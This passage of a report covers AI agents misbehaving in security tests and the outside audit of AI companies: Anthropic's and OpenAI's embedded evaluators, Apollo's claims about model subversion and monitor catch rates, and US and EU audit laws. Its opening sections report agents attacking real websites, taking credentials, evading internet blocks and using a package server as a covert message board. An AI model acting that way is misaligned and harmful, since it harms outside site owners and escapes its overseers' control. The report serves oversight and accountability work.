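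Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a scenario in which the model had to help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular made up the company's name and believed that it matched no real business, but somebody owned a website at that name. In most runs, the models attacked the simulated company as intended, but in a handful they attacked the real site, took credentials and got into a production database. One model went to another site with a similar name and obtained publicly posted credentials there.

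OpenAI said the testers had told its models that they had no internet access. A model that accepted this could reasonably have treated anything it reached as part of the simulation, so the set-up was mostly at fault and these runs are weak evidence that the agents disregarded a rule.

Irregular said such incidents occur in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. ComplexDiscovery reported that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which Claude had reached outside systems. Irregular added that such cases are hard to pick out with ordinary monitoring tools, which also flag the attacks that are meant to be part of the test.

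The Record reported criticism of Irregular for adding nothing new and not saying how many incidents there had been. Readers can't estimate that number from "fewer than one in 10,000" without knowing how many simulations were run. Irregular had already stressed that all the public disclosures concerned one underlying issue, but one issue can cause several break-ins, and the owner of an attacked site will want to know how many. Irregular also waited to publish its post until its customers had made their statements, which was considerate towards the AI companies but didn't help outsiders learn the facts sooner.

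### What testers owe to people outside the test

| Tests run by | Internet access | Limits that the testers gave the agents |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Off, but agents got around the block | Use only the specified flaw |
| AISI | On, deliberately | Networks in and out of scope, but nothing about how to use the internet |
| Irregular | On, by mistake | No internet access, according to OpenAI |

Since these incidents, the testers have mostly proposed better containment. AISI plans finer control over network access, live monitoring, and checks that an agent can solve each task by the intended route. Irregular wants to recheck invented names before every run, because someone could register a website under one of them between runs. OpenAI said it would review how it and its testers agree on scope, internet access, credential handling, monitoring, when to stop a test, and whom to notify.

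Clearer instructions would help, but technical limits are also needed, because the Hugging Face agents joined the attack after recognising that it was out of scope. An agent that needs to download tools doesn't need to open GitHub accounts or send messages, so AISI could have let its agents fetch files and blocked them from posting. Such a block would still need testing, since OpenAI's agents used a package server as a message board.

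Irregular argues that some tests need internet access because real attackers use it. This is a fair argument for tests of hacking ability, but a weaker one for tests of community norms, because a tester can copy a whole project and pay people who know its customs to play the maintainers. If a test needs the real community, the community's members should agree first. Maintainers could agree to receive test contributions at unannounced times over several months, which would preserve some of the surprise. They couldn't consent for a passer-by like Demir, so someone would have to watch the test and step in as soon as a stranger got involved.

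Wikipedia already requires bot operators to be identifiable and to repair any damage, which covers much of what a community would want after such an incident. A red team could also give a platform's staff a list of its test accounts and a person to call, without revealing either to the agents. With that list, GitHub could have traced the two fake developers to AISI at once.

Testers can tell the people affected only if they know what their agents did. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what its agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, warned that other organisations may have no comparable process, and advised them to check whether their logs would let them reconstruct an agent's instructions, credentials and outside contacts. Hugging Face's experience shows why this matters, because for five days after it disclosed the attack, the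 public had no explanation of who was responsible, and the company had reported it to law enforcement.

### How an investigation differs from a scheduled audit

A scheduled audit has to find out whether an agent breaks a rule, but the investigators at OpenAI started with a known violation and could spend all their time on what had happened and why. Their evidence can't show how often such violations happen among agents in general, because the transcripts were selected for relevance and came from agents that used the message board.

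An auditor who plans ahead can also decide what to record, while an investigator has to work with whatever has survived. OpenAI's switch to a fresh copy of Artifactory on 6 July wiped the earlier messages from the board, although OpenAI reports that it preserved the old server's storage. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and barred its own researchers from using it. This was a sensible precaution, but it kept the outside team from rerunning the agents to test an explanation. A company could instead keep a sealed copy that investigators may run under supervision.

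The investigation was also narrower than METR would have liked. According to The Decoder, METR had called for investigations that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would work, and acknowledged that this could take weeks or months. The agreement with OpenAI left out both. Six days were enough to produce a useful, detailed account of what the agents did, but that account can't show whether the next model will do the same.

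All of this depended on OpenAI choosing to let investigators in, and by the time it agreed to the scope it already knew a good deal about the event. By contrast, a company that commissions a scheduled audit usually sets the terms before it knows the result. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they had worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of their decisions during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An unpaid investigator can want access the next year as much as Gujarat's auditors wanted the next year's fee. METR's later agreements with AI companies put evaluators in place before anything goes wrong, which should at least make access less of a favour.

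The investigators and OpenAI agreed on the scope of the investigation. Hugging Face published its own technical timeline, but could describe only what it had seen from its side of the attack.

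## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI after the event. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company for longer, and before anyone knew what they would find. These embedded evaluators check safety claims and company commitments, such as a claim that training hasn't taught a model to work against its developer. They don't check whether agents follow the norms of the communities where they act, and neither company has announced an assignment concerning a website's bot policy or a project's disclosure rule. The agreements are still useful to anyone planning such an audit, because the parties had to settle whom an evaluator may talk to, what the company may remove from a report, and what the evaluator may say about the removals.

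### Why evaluators wanted to start earlier

Outside testers used to do most of their work shortly before a model's release. OpenAI says that since GPT-4 it has given some of them early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. For GPT-5 it arranged outside tests of long unsupervised work, deception and hacking, among other things.

*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) gives three reasons why testing the final checkpoint isn't enough. Apollo studies scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer in pursuit of other goals. First, a scheming model could do serious harm while the company is using it internally, long before release. Second, the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester with access only to the model can't see. Third, a model may recognise that it is being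 tested.

The Hugging Face attack supports the first two points. It came mainly from an internal research model, after OpenAI had missed early warning signs, and no test of a finished product could have caught it.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators as a first step towards slowing AI development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Apollo welcomed the pledges but warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the programmes might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings barely influenced the companies' decisions.

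OpenAI had already tried a small version from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test its monitoring of agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI accompanied the two on site and gave them devices that never left the building. They could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report and could redact sensitive information from the broad summary released to the public. METR and Redwood weren't allowed to disclose those redactions on their own, so readers couldn't know whether the summary left out something important.

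### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR's employee-like access had begun. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Anthropic therefore shares this information with evaluators, who publish evidence and conclusions.

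There are three tiers of access, which Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes as follows:

| Tier | What the evaluator gets | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can publicly challenge the redactions |
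| Third | Employee-like access | Similar to the second tier |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's employees may talk to the METR staff as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026). The METR staff have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture.

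METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

SecureBio, the non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving it more access and publication rights afterwards. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, is due to evaluate models, attack them as an adversary would, and assess whether they behave as intended. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face and others.

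Anthropic has said that evaluators of advanced models need expertise, independence, enough access, and freedom to publish. SecureBio's current terms don't meet the last condition, since Anthropic could refuse permission to publish an unwelcome review. This restriction may be reasonable for a topic where a careless sentence could help someone make a weapon, but a rule allowing redactions would also address that danger without letting Anthropic suppress the rest of the report.

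Independence is the harder condition for Accenture to meet. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A consulting group can earn money from an AI company's products in many ways, such as helping clients install them. Readers of Faculty's findings would need to know what Anthropic pays for the evaluation and how much other business Accenture does with or through Anthropic. In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported more honestly when the plant they were auditing didn't choose and pay them.

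### What Anthropic removed from METR's November report

Three weeks after the announcement, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post that this work had begun well before the embedded programme and was separate from it (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

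METR analysed about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. One basis for this estimate, quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, was that Anthropic's models appeared to have gained as much on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years to October 2025. METR's researchers thought AI itself caused much of the speed-up, though they disagreed among themselves about some details.

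Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this in a summary at the top and includes a table of which important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what was driving the acceleration would give others a roadmap and worsen the risks METR was worried about.

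His argument is plausible, and METR's disclosures let readers see where evidence is missing, but readers still have to take a good deal on trust. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different estimate.

Anthropic had a broader right to redact the November report than the one it announced for embedded evaluators. It could remove any non-public information from the report, whereas the newer October terms limit redactions to predefined categories. Whether those terms would have let METR publish more depends on how Anthropic wrote the categories. If one covered anything useful to a competitor, METR could have published little more than it did.

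### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it linked to its commitments under the White House Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quote the announcement. Depending on the evaluation, assessors can use checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and talk to the staff responsible.

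| Assessor | Assignment |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, followed by a test of its monitoring |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss after the first stage of training, and how to improve them |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity, to help monitor and debug training |

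Reinforcement learning is the training stage in which a model learns from rewards for its answers and actions. Within the chosen run, METR can set its own priorities, query the relevant checkpoints, search records of what the model did, and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. The second METR assignment was only a preliminary agreement when OpenAI announced it.

Goodfire's work looks more like consulting than auditing. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but Goodfire still has a reason to please OpenAI if it might receive another offer.

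### Apollo's terms

Apollo Research published more about its arrangement than most auditors do. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) states that six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. If all six work full time, they will spend about 500 working days there in total, compared with at most 18 on site for the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

They are to assess four claims. The first is that training didn't give models an incentive for subversion, which Apollo defines as undermining the alignment or control of the model itself or its successors. The second is that strong evaluations and red teaming don't bring out subversion. The third is that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and the fourth is that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo will publish one report on the first claim and another on the rest, including the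 questions it couldn't answer.

Its access covers only the agreed claims and particular models and periods. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, it includes relevant code and data, reinforcement learning results with the available reasoning and rewards, and the ability to query checkpoints. OpenAI may withhold material that is technically infeasible to share or that raises security or intellectual property concerns, but it has agreed not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable.

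The same limit applies to redactions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not request removals simply because a finding is unwelcome. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Redactions could still leave the public with a conclusion and very little evidence for it, which is roughly what happened with METR's report on Anthropic.

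The rule on conversations is stricter. Apollo's staff may discuss confidential matters only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though Apollo can suggest names. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reported that Apollo's staff work on OpenAI's equipment and that formal conversations must go on record. If an unauthorised employee approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

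Apollo also can't publish information based on what an employee says unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an authorised engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week in October. If Apollo can find the gap in the monitoring records, it can report the gap. If those records fall outside the agreed period, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can publish that and explain how it limits the conclusions, but presumably can't publish what the engineer said.

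There is a reasonable case for a rule like this. Employees can be wrong or repeat gossip, and the company can later be held to a formal statement. But attestation gives OpenAI control over the kind of information that outsiders can't get from files. An employee who wants to report a problem quietly also has little protection if the company has to join the conversation or confirm what she said.

Placed next to METR's terms at Anthropic, the differences are mostly about scope and people:

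| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about subversion, for agreed models and periods |
| Contact with staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague on alignment risk | Authorised staff only; Apollo can propose others |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds as infeasible, insecure or intellectual property |
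| Redactions | Narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, including evidence |
| Right to discuss redactions | Yes, including whether they were justified | Yes, including their effect on the conclusions |

The off-limits row may matter most. Anthropic lists the subjects it won't share, so METR can tell in advance what it will miss. OpenAI instead gives reasons it may withhold information, and Apollo can learn how broadly they apply only by asking. An "intellectual property" exception could cover almost anything about how a company trains its models.

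On 14 October, METR proposed its own terms for such work, which would have developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Both arrangements do well on openness about limits. Apollo's rules on staff fall short of allowing private interviews, and Anthropic's come closer, at least as the company describes them.

### What the four claims would take

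By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were disputing how much of OpenAI's work the pilot covered. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had taken the pilot's whole scope to be one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. He said the assessors had access to transcripts, monitors, staff and the company's largest training run so far, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions during the talks.

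Chen confirmed that the run was OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run by computing power. Records from it would help much more with some of Apollo's claims than with others.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What one training run can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Training didn't incentivise subversion | Rewards and behaviour from every stage of training | Good evidence, but only about that stage |
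| Tests don't elicit subversion | Freedom to design tests and run them on the models | Checkpoints to test |
| No attempts during internal use | Records of what models did for OpenAI's staff | Very little |
| Reasoning behind subversion is detectable | Models' reasoning, the monitors, and known cases to try them on | Reasoning, and examples of what the monitors flagged |

The claims also depend on one another. Suppose Apollo searches the records of internal use with a monitor that catches 80% of attempts. The monitor would miss a single attempt 20% of the time, but it would miss all of three separate attempts less than 1% of the time. A search that finds nothing is therefore fairly good evidence against repeated subversion but weak evidence against one serious case. The evidence is even weaker if nobody knows the monitor's catch rate, so Apollo has to make progress on the fourth claim before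 it can say much about the third.

Apollo could plant examples of subversive reasoning and measure what share the monitor flags. If it planted 60 and the monitor flagged them all, the monitor could still miss up to about 5% of similar cases. That limit might not hold for a model that had learned to disguise its reasoning, because its reasoning might not resemble the planted examples.

Nightingale, a non-profit AI safety research group, argued in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and "insufficient" for the job. Nightingale expected Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. That seems right for the third claim if Meinke's description is accurate, because a training run contains almost nothing about internal use.

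The two sides may partly be talking about different stages of Apollo's work. OpenAI's announcement described two, and Chen referred to "initial" access, so he may have meant only the first. But for that stage OpenAI promised access to selected public and unreleased models as well as checkpoints, and access to part of one model's training would be narrower than that. Neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, which is the detail an outsider would most need to judge the dispute.

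### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Some researchers had objected to the programme before Apollo did. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to be really allowed to talk to employees. She explained why interviews matter: "They tell you what you’re missing." None of the four could read the company's internal Slack messages.

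OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and have a process for getting statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors had deep access to the tools and models most important for the claims they were checking.

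OpenAI's answer is a fair defence of a pilot, but it doesn't show that the pilot matches what Altman promised. Ordinary employees don't need permission to have a substantive conversation with a colleague. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Transluce, one of the assessors, said its access wasn't comparable to an employee's. That is better evidence than a critic's reading of the terms, since Transluce knows what access it received and had little to gain by complaining. Mowshowitz reached the same view of the promise, but welcomed the programme because OpenAI had undertaken it voluntarily and chosen credible partners.

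An assessor also doesn't always need the same access as an employee. METR can look for misaligned behaviour in a training run without reading unrelated company messages. But access to Slack would have helped in reconstructing OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack, in which on-call staff had advised that a run didn't need to stop. To establish what a company knew and did, assessors need its internal messages, or at least interviews that the company hasn't arranged.

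Apollo had said that the pilot's terms didn't meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, but it went ahead. It might have decided that limited access was better than none, or hoped to gain more access from inside. Its right to describe the limits proved valuable within weeks. Under the summer pilot's rules, METR and Redwood couldn't have told the public about a redaction on their own.

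### Whether METR is independent

METR has the widest access at Anthropic and two of the assignments at OpenAI, so both programmes depend heavily on its independence. It relies on donations instead of fees, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. METR acknowledges in *Featured Research* that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, which let it use their models for free.

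The cost of those tokens is probably a minor problem, since the roughly $400,000 in credits for the Hugging Face investigation was less than 1% of the new commitments. Access to unreleased models is harder to replace, because no donor can provide it. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR's reports would lose much of their value.

METR has been unusually frank about the effect of such pressures. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses that METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and in some cases left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR said it stood by its conclusions and that future assessments should have clearer disclosure standards. Omitting a claim one can't defend is ordinary caution, but avoiding comparisons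 is more of a concession, since comparing companies is one of the main things a regulator or customer would want to do.

Another objection concerns METR's origins. It began as part of the Alignment Research Center, for which Open Philanthropy, a large funder, appears to have recommended about $1.5 million in grants in 2022. Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive at the time, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic and sister of its chief executive. METR announced in December 2023 that it was becoming a separate non-profit, and a grant to its parent organisation years ago is fairly weak evidence about its judgement now. Even so, an auditor of a listed company would be expected to disclose a tie of this kind.

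METR's record is better evidence. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. It concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support this argument (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave METR wider access five months later, so publishing an unfavourable review didn't end the relationship. This one case doesn't show what would happen after a finding that could delay a product or damage a share sale.

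Anthropic and OpenAI both kept the power to choose their evaluators. Anthropic compares its programme to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. But banks don't select their examiners and can't remove one they dislike. Experts quoted by Reuters raised the same concern about both AI companies.

### Staff who move, leak or run out of time

Reuters reported that the companies feared evaluators' staff could take confidential information to competitors, and METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR has disclosed two security incidents from earlier in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. An organisation that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target, so a company being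 audited also has to assess its auditor's security.

A waiting period before evaluators could take a job at any AI company would lower the risk of leaks. It would also make evaluators more independent, because an evaluator who hopes to work for the audited company next year has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if the evaluator's employer takes no fee. But good researchers might refuse the work, and the field already has few qualified people.

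Having too few evaluators is a problem even when they have complete access. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expected METR's team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents while also designing its own tests. Krell's employer sells security services, but the Hugging Face investigation supports his view, since three people there had to leave most of the reading of 1,300 transcripts to AI agents.

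A small team can reduce the problem by choosing a narrow claim, as Apollo did, and sampling records at random. Six people can't read everything Anthropic's agents did in a month, but they could read 300 randomly chosen logs and put an upper bound of about 1% on the rate of violations they can recognise. They would need the right to draw the sample themselves. A team that relies on staff to point it to interesting cases may learn more about each one without learning how common such cases are.

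### Asking an embedded evaluator about a community's norms

With the same access, an embedded evaluator could check a developer's claim that its training doesn't encourage its coding agent to hide its authorship, which a kernel maintainer can't do from a patch. The evaluator could look for training tasks where the agent received a higher reward for leaving out a required disclosure. It could then take checkpoints from before and after the training stage that included those tasks, and compare how they behave on private copies of projects with different disclosure rules. It could also draw a random sample of the company's own contributions to public projects and count how many carried the required disclosure.

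Apollo's four claims are a workable model for this. "Training did not incentivise subversion" would become "training did not incentivise undisclosed contributions", and the claim about internal use would cover agents that the company's staff run on outside projects. Some of the evidence would be easier to assess than evidence of subversion, because a program can check for a missing disclosure tag, while researchers may disagree about whether a model was trying to undermine its successor.

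Somebody would have to get the claim into the agreement, though. Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated the scope with evaluators whose main concern is loss of control over AI, and maintainers and Wikipedia editors took no part in those talks. A community would also want a say over redactions. A company could reasonably hide how it computes rewards, but a maintainer deciding whether to accept an agent's patches would need to know at least how many contributions were in the sample, how many lacked a disclosure, and which dated version of the rule the evaluator applied.

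## Laws and pledges that call for outside audits

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their embedded evaluators and negotiated what those evaluators could examine. Laws can take some of these choices away from companies. Illinois and California passed laws on AI audits in 2026, and the European Union changed the timetable of its AI Act. Nearly all of these rules concern catastrophic risks or compliance with other laws rather than community norms, but they will influence who works as an auditor and on what terms.

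| Measure | Does a company need an outside check? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yes, every year, for covered hiring tools | Enforced since July 2023 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, every year, for large developers | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California, SB 813 | No | State's criteria for auditors due by 1 January 2028 |
| California, AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register | 1 January 2029 |
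| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Only for some | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes for companies that signed it, with exceptions | Published July 2025 |
| White House Accord | Promised, but not enforceable | Signed 29 September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | It would for some developers | Not law by 1 December 2026 |

### What happened to New York's hiring audits

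Only Local Law 144 has been in force long enough for anyone to study the results. It covers software that scores or ranks people for hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have had an independent auditor check it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor can't have helped build or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

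The auditor's main job is to calculate impact ratios. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. US employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although it might face a discrimination claim under other laws.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked whether 391 employers had posted audit reports and notices to candidates. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or 4.6%, and notices from 13.

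The other 373 may not have broken the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions, including a human's. An employer whose recruiters also read the applications can decide that the score is just one factor among several, and it doesn't have to disclose that decision. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has one that it considers exempt, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

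Employers' discretion may also explain why nearly all the posted audits had ratios above 0.8. An employer that gets a bad result can avoid publishing it by dropping the tool or using it in a way the employer considers exempt.

The city's own inspectors didn't make up for this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reviewed how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The department had examined 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. This counts violations rather than companies, so 17 out of 32 isn't a violation rate. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, three quarters of the calls never reached the department.

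Auditors in Gujarat filed false reports, whereas most employers in New York posted no report at all, which left little for anyone to recheck. A small change to the law would help. Employers using any scoring tool could file a short statement of why they think it is exempt, and inspectors could check a random sample. AI agents would raise the same problem if operators could privately decide that a norm doesn't cover them, as Perplexity did with robots.txt, though Perplexity did argue its case in public.

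### Illinois: audits against a company's own framework

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The law requires audits of frontier developers (companies that build the most advanced models) if they earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. An official can check revenue much more easily than how heavily a recruiter relied on a score, so a company will find it harder to decide quietly that it is exempt.

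Law firms describe the audit's scope differently. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an annual audit of developers' compliance with their obligations in general. DLA Piper (2026) quotes a narrower duty, an "independent audit of compliance" with the section on frontier AI frameworks. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* also gives this narrower reading, which the quoted wording makes more likely.

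A frontier AI framework is a document in which a developer explains how it handles catastrophic risks. The bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the topics a framework must cover, including risk assessment, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the risks of using models inside the company. Developers write their own promises on the topics the state sets, so an auditor mostly checks whether they kept those promises. An auditor can test whether a company kept a promise to check every model's hacking ability before staff use it, but a promise to "consider appropriate testing" is almost impossible to break. This gives developers a reason to write vague promises, unless customers or the attorney general object.

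The law is stricter about the auditor. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the law was signed, adds that the auditor's pay may not depend on the results. Wilson Sonsini explains that the auditor also gets access to unredacted material. The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Auditors of AI developers have no standards comparable to those financial auditors have had for decades, so two audit firms could do very different amounts of work and both claim to meet the requirement.

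The auditor must report whether the developer complied and make recommendations. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a "high-level summary" on its website, but readers can't compare it with the original. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, those maximums are 0.2% and 0.6% of revenue, and a published finding of non-compliance might cost it more.

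### California: who may call themselves an auditor

California's two laws, both signed on 9 September 2026, regulate auditors but don't require anyone to hire one. Both changed a great deal before they passed. A 2025 analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes a version of SB 813 under which private bodies would have certified that developers exercised care and decertified models that fell short. In July 2026 the bill still included a new state commission and audits against an "advanced safety standard", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The legislature removed all of these provisions before the final vote.

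The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) retains only a way for the state to recognise good auditors. The Government Operations Agency, which oversees much of the state's administration, has until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they can assess risks, employ people with enough technical skill, manage conflicts of interest, and remain free of the assessed company's control. An IVO may accept market rates from the company it assesses but not payment that depends on the result. The agency must also have procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, for instance after a misleading audit report or a lapse in cybersecurity.

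Each IVO will send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods, governance and funding. The report needn't include findings about the companies the IVO audited.

Hiring an IVO gives a company a small advantage in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, "the fact that an audit has been performed" under an identified standard is relevant but not conclusive. The wording doesn't require the company to pass the audit, and an unfavourable report could presumably help the person suing. It is unclear which standards will count, because the final text gives the agency detailed instructions about criteria for auditors but very few about standards for AI systems. Companies don't have to take part, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework".

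AB 1405 applies to more auditors but has looser entry requirements. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the same agency. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a covered audit is one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, the laws it audits against, any certifications or accreditations it holds, and an operating procedure that lists its standards and explains any claims about its accuracy. Nobody tests whether the procedure works, and the state's website must make clear that registration isn't an endorsement.

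The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill as premature because the field lacks objective standards for judging an auditor's quality, according to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal. That objection has some merit, since buyers may assume a registered auditor is competent. But the registry should at least let them compare auditors' stated methods, and it gives people somewhere to report misconduct.

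The rules on conflicts are more detailed than SB 813's:

- An auditor can't have a financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as one.
- It can't audit a control that it designed, built or operated for the client. AIUC, which helps companies fill gaps before testing their agents, might have trouble with this rule if its tests counted as covered audits.
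- It can't assign someone who held a relevant job at the client in the past 12 months.
- Individual auditors can't seek or accept a job with the client while they are working on the audit.

An earlier version would have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before joining the client. The enacted text lets them join as soon as they finish their part of the audit, so an auditor who hopes for a job there still has a reason to be lenient. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards are exempt from the specific rules on conflicts and report contents, and complaints about them go to the state accountancy board.

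The report must list the audit's limitations, including any material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had. This requirement is useful because it would reveal restrictions like those Apollo complained about at OpenAI. However, the auditor has to give the report only to the client, and nobody has to publish it. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration after it has had a chance to respond, and the agency can refer it to the attorney general.

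### The European Union: mostly self-assessment

The EU AI Act requires checks before a company sells a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring, policing or medical devices. Member states approve organisations, usually private, called notified bodies to do these checks. A notified body may examine the training data and run its own tests, and if other means fail it can demand access to the trained model.

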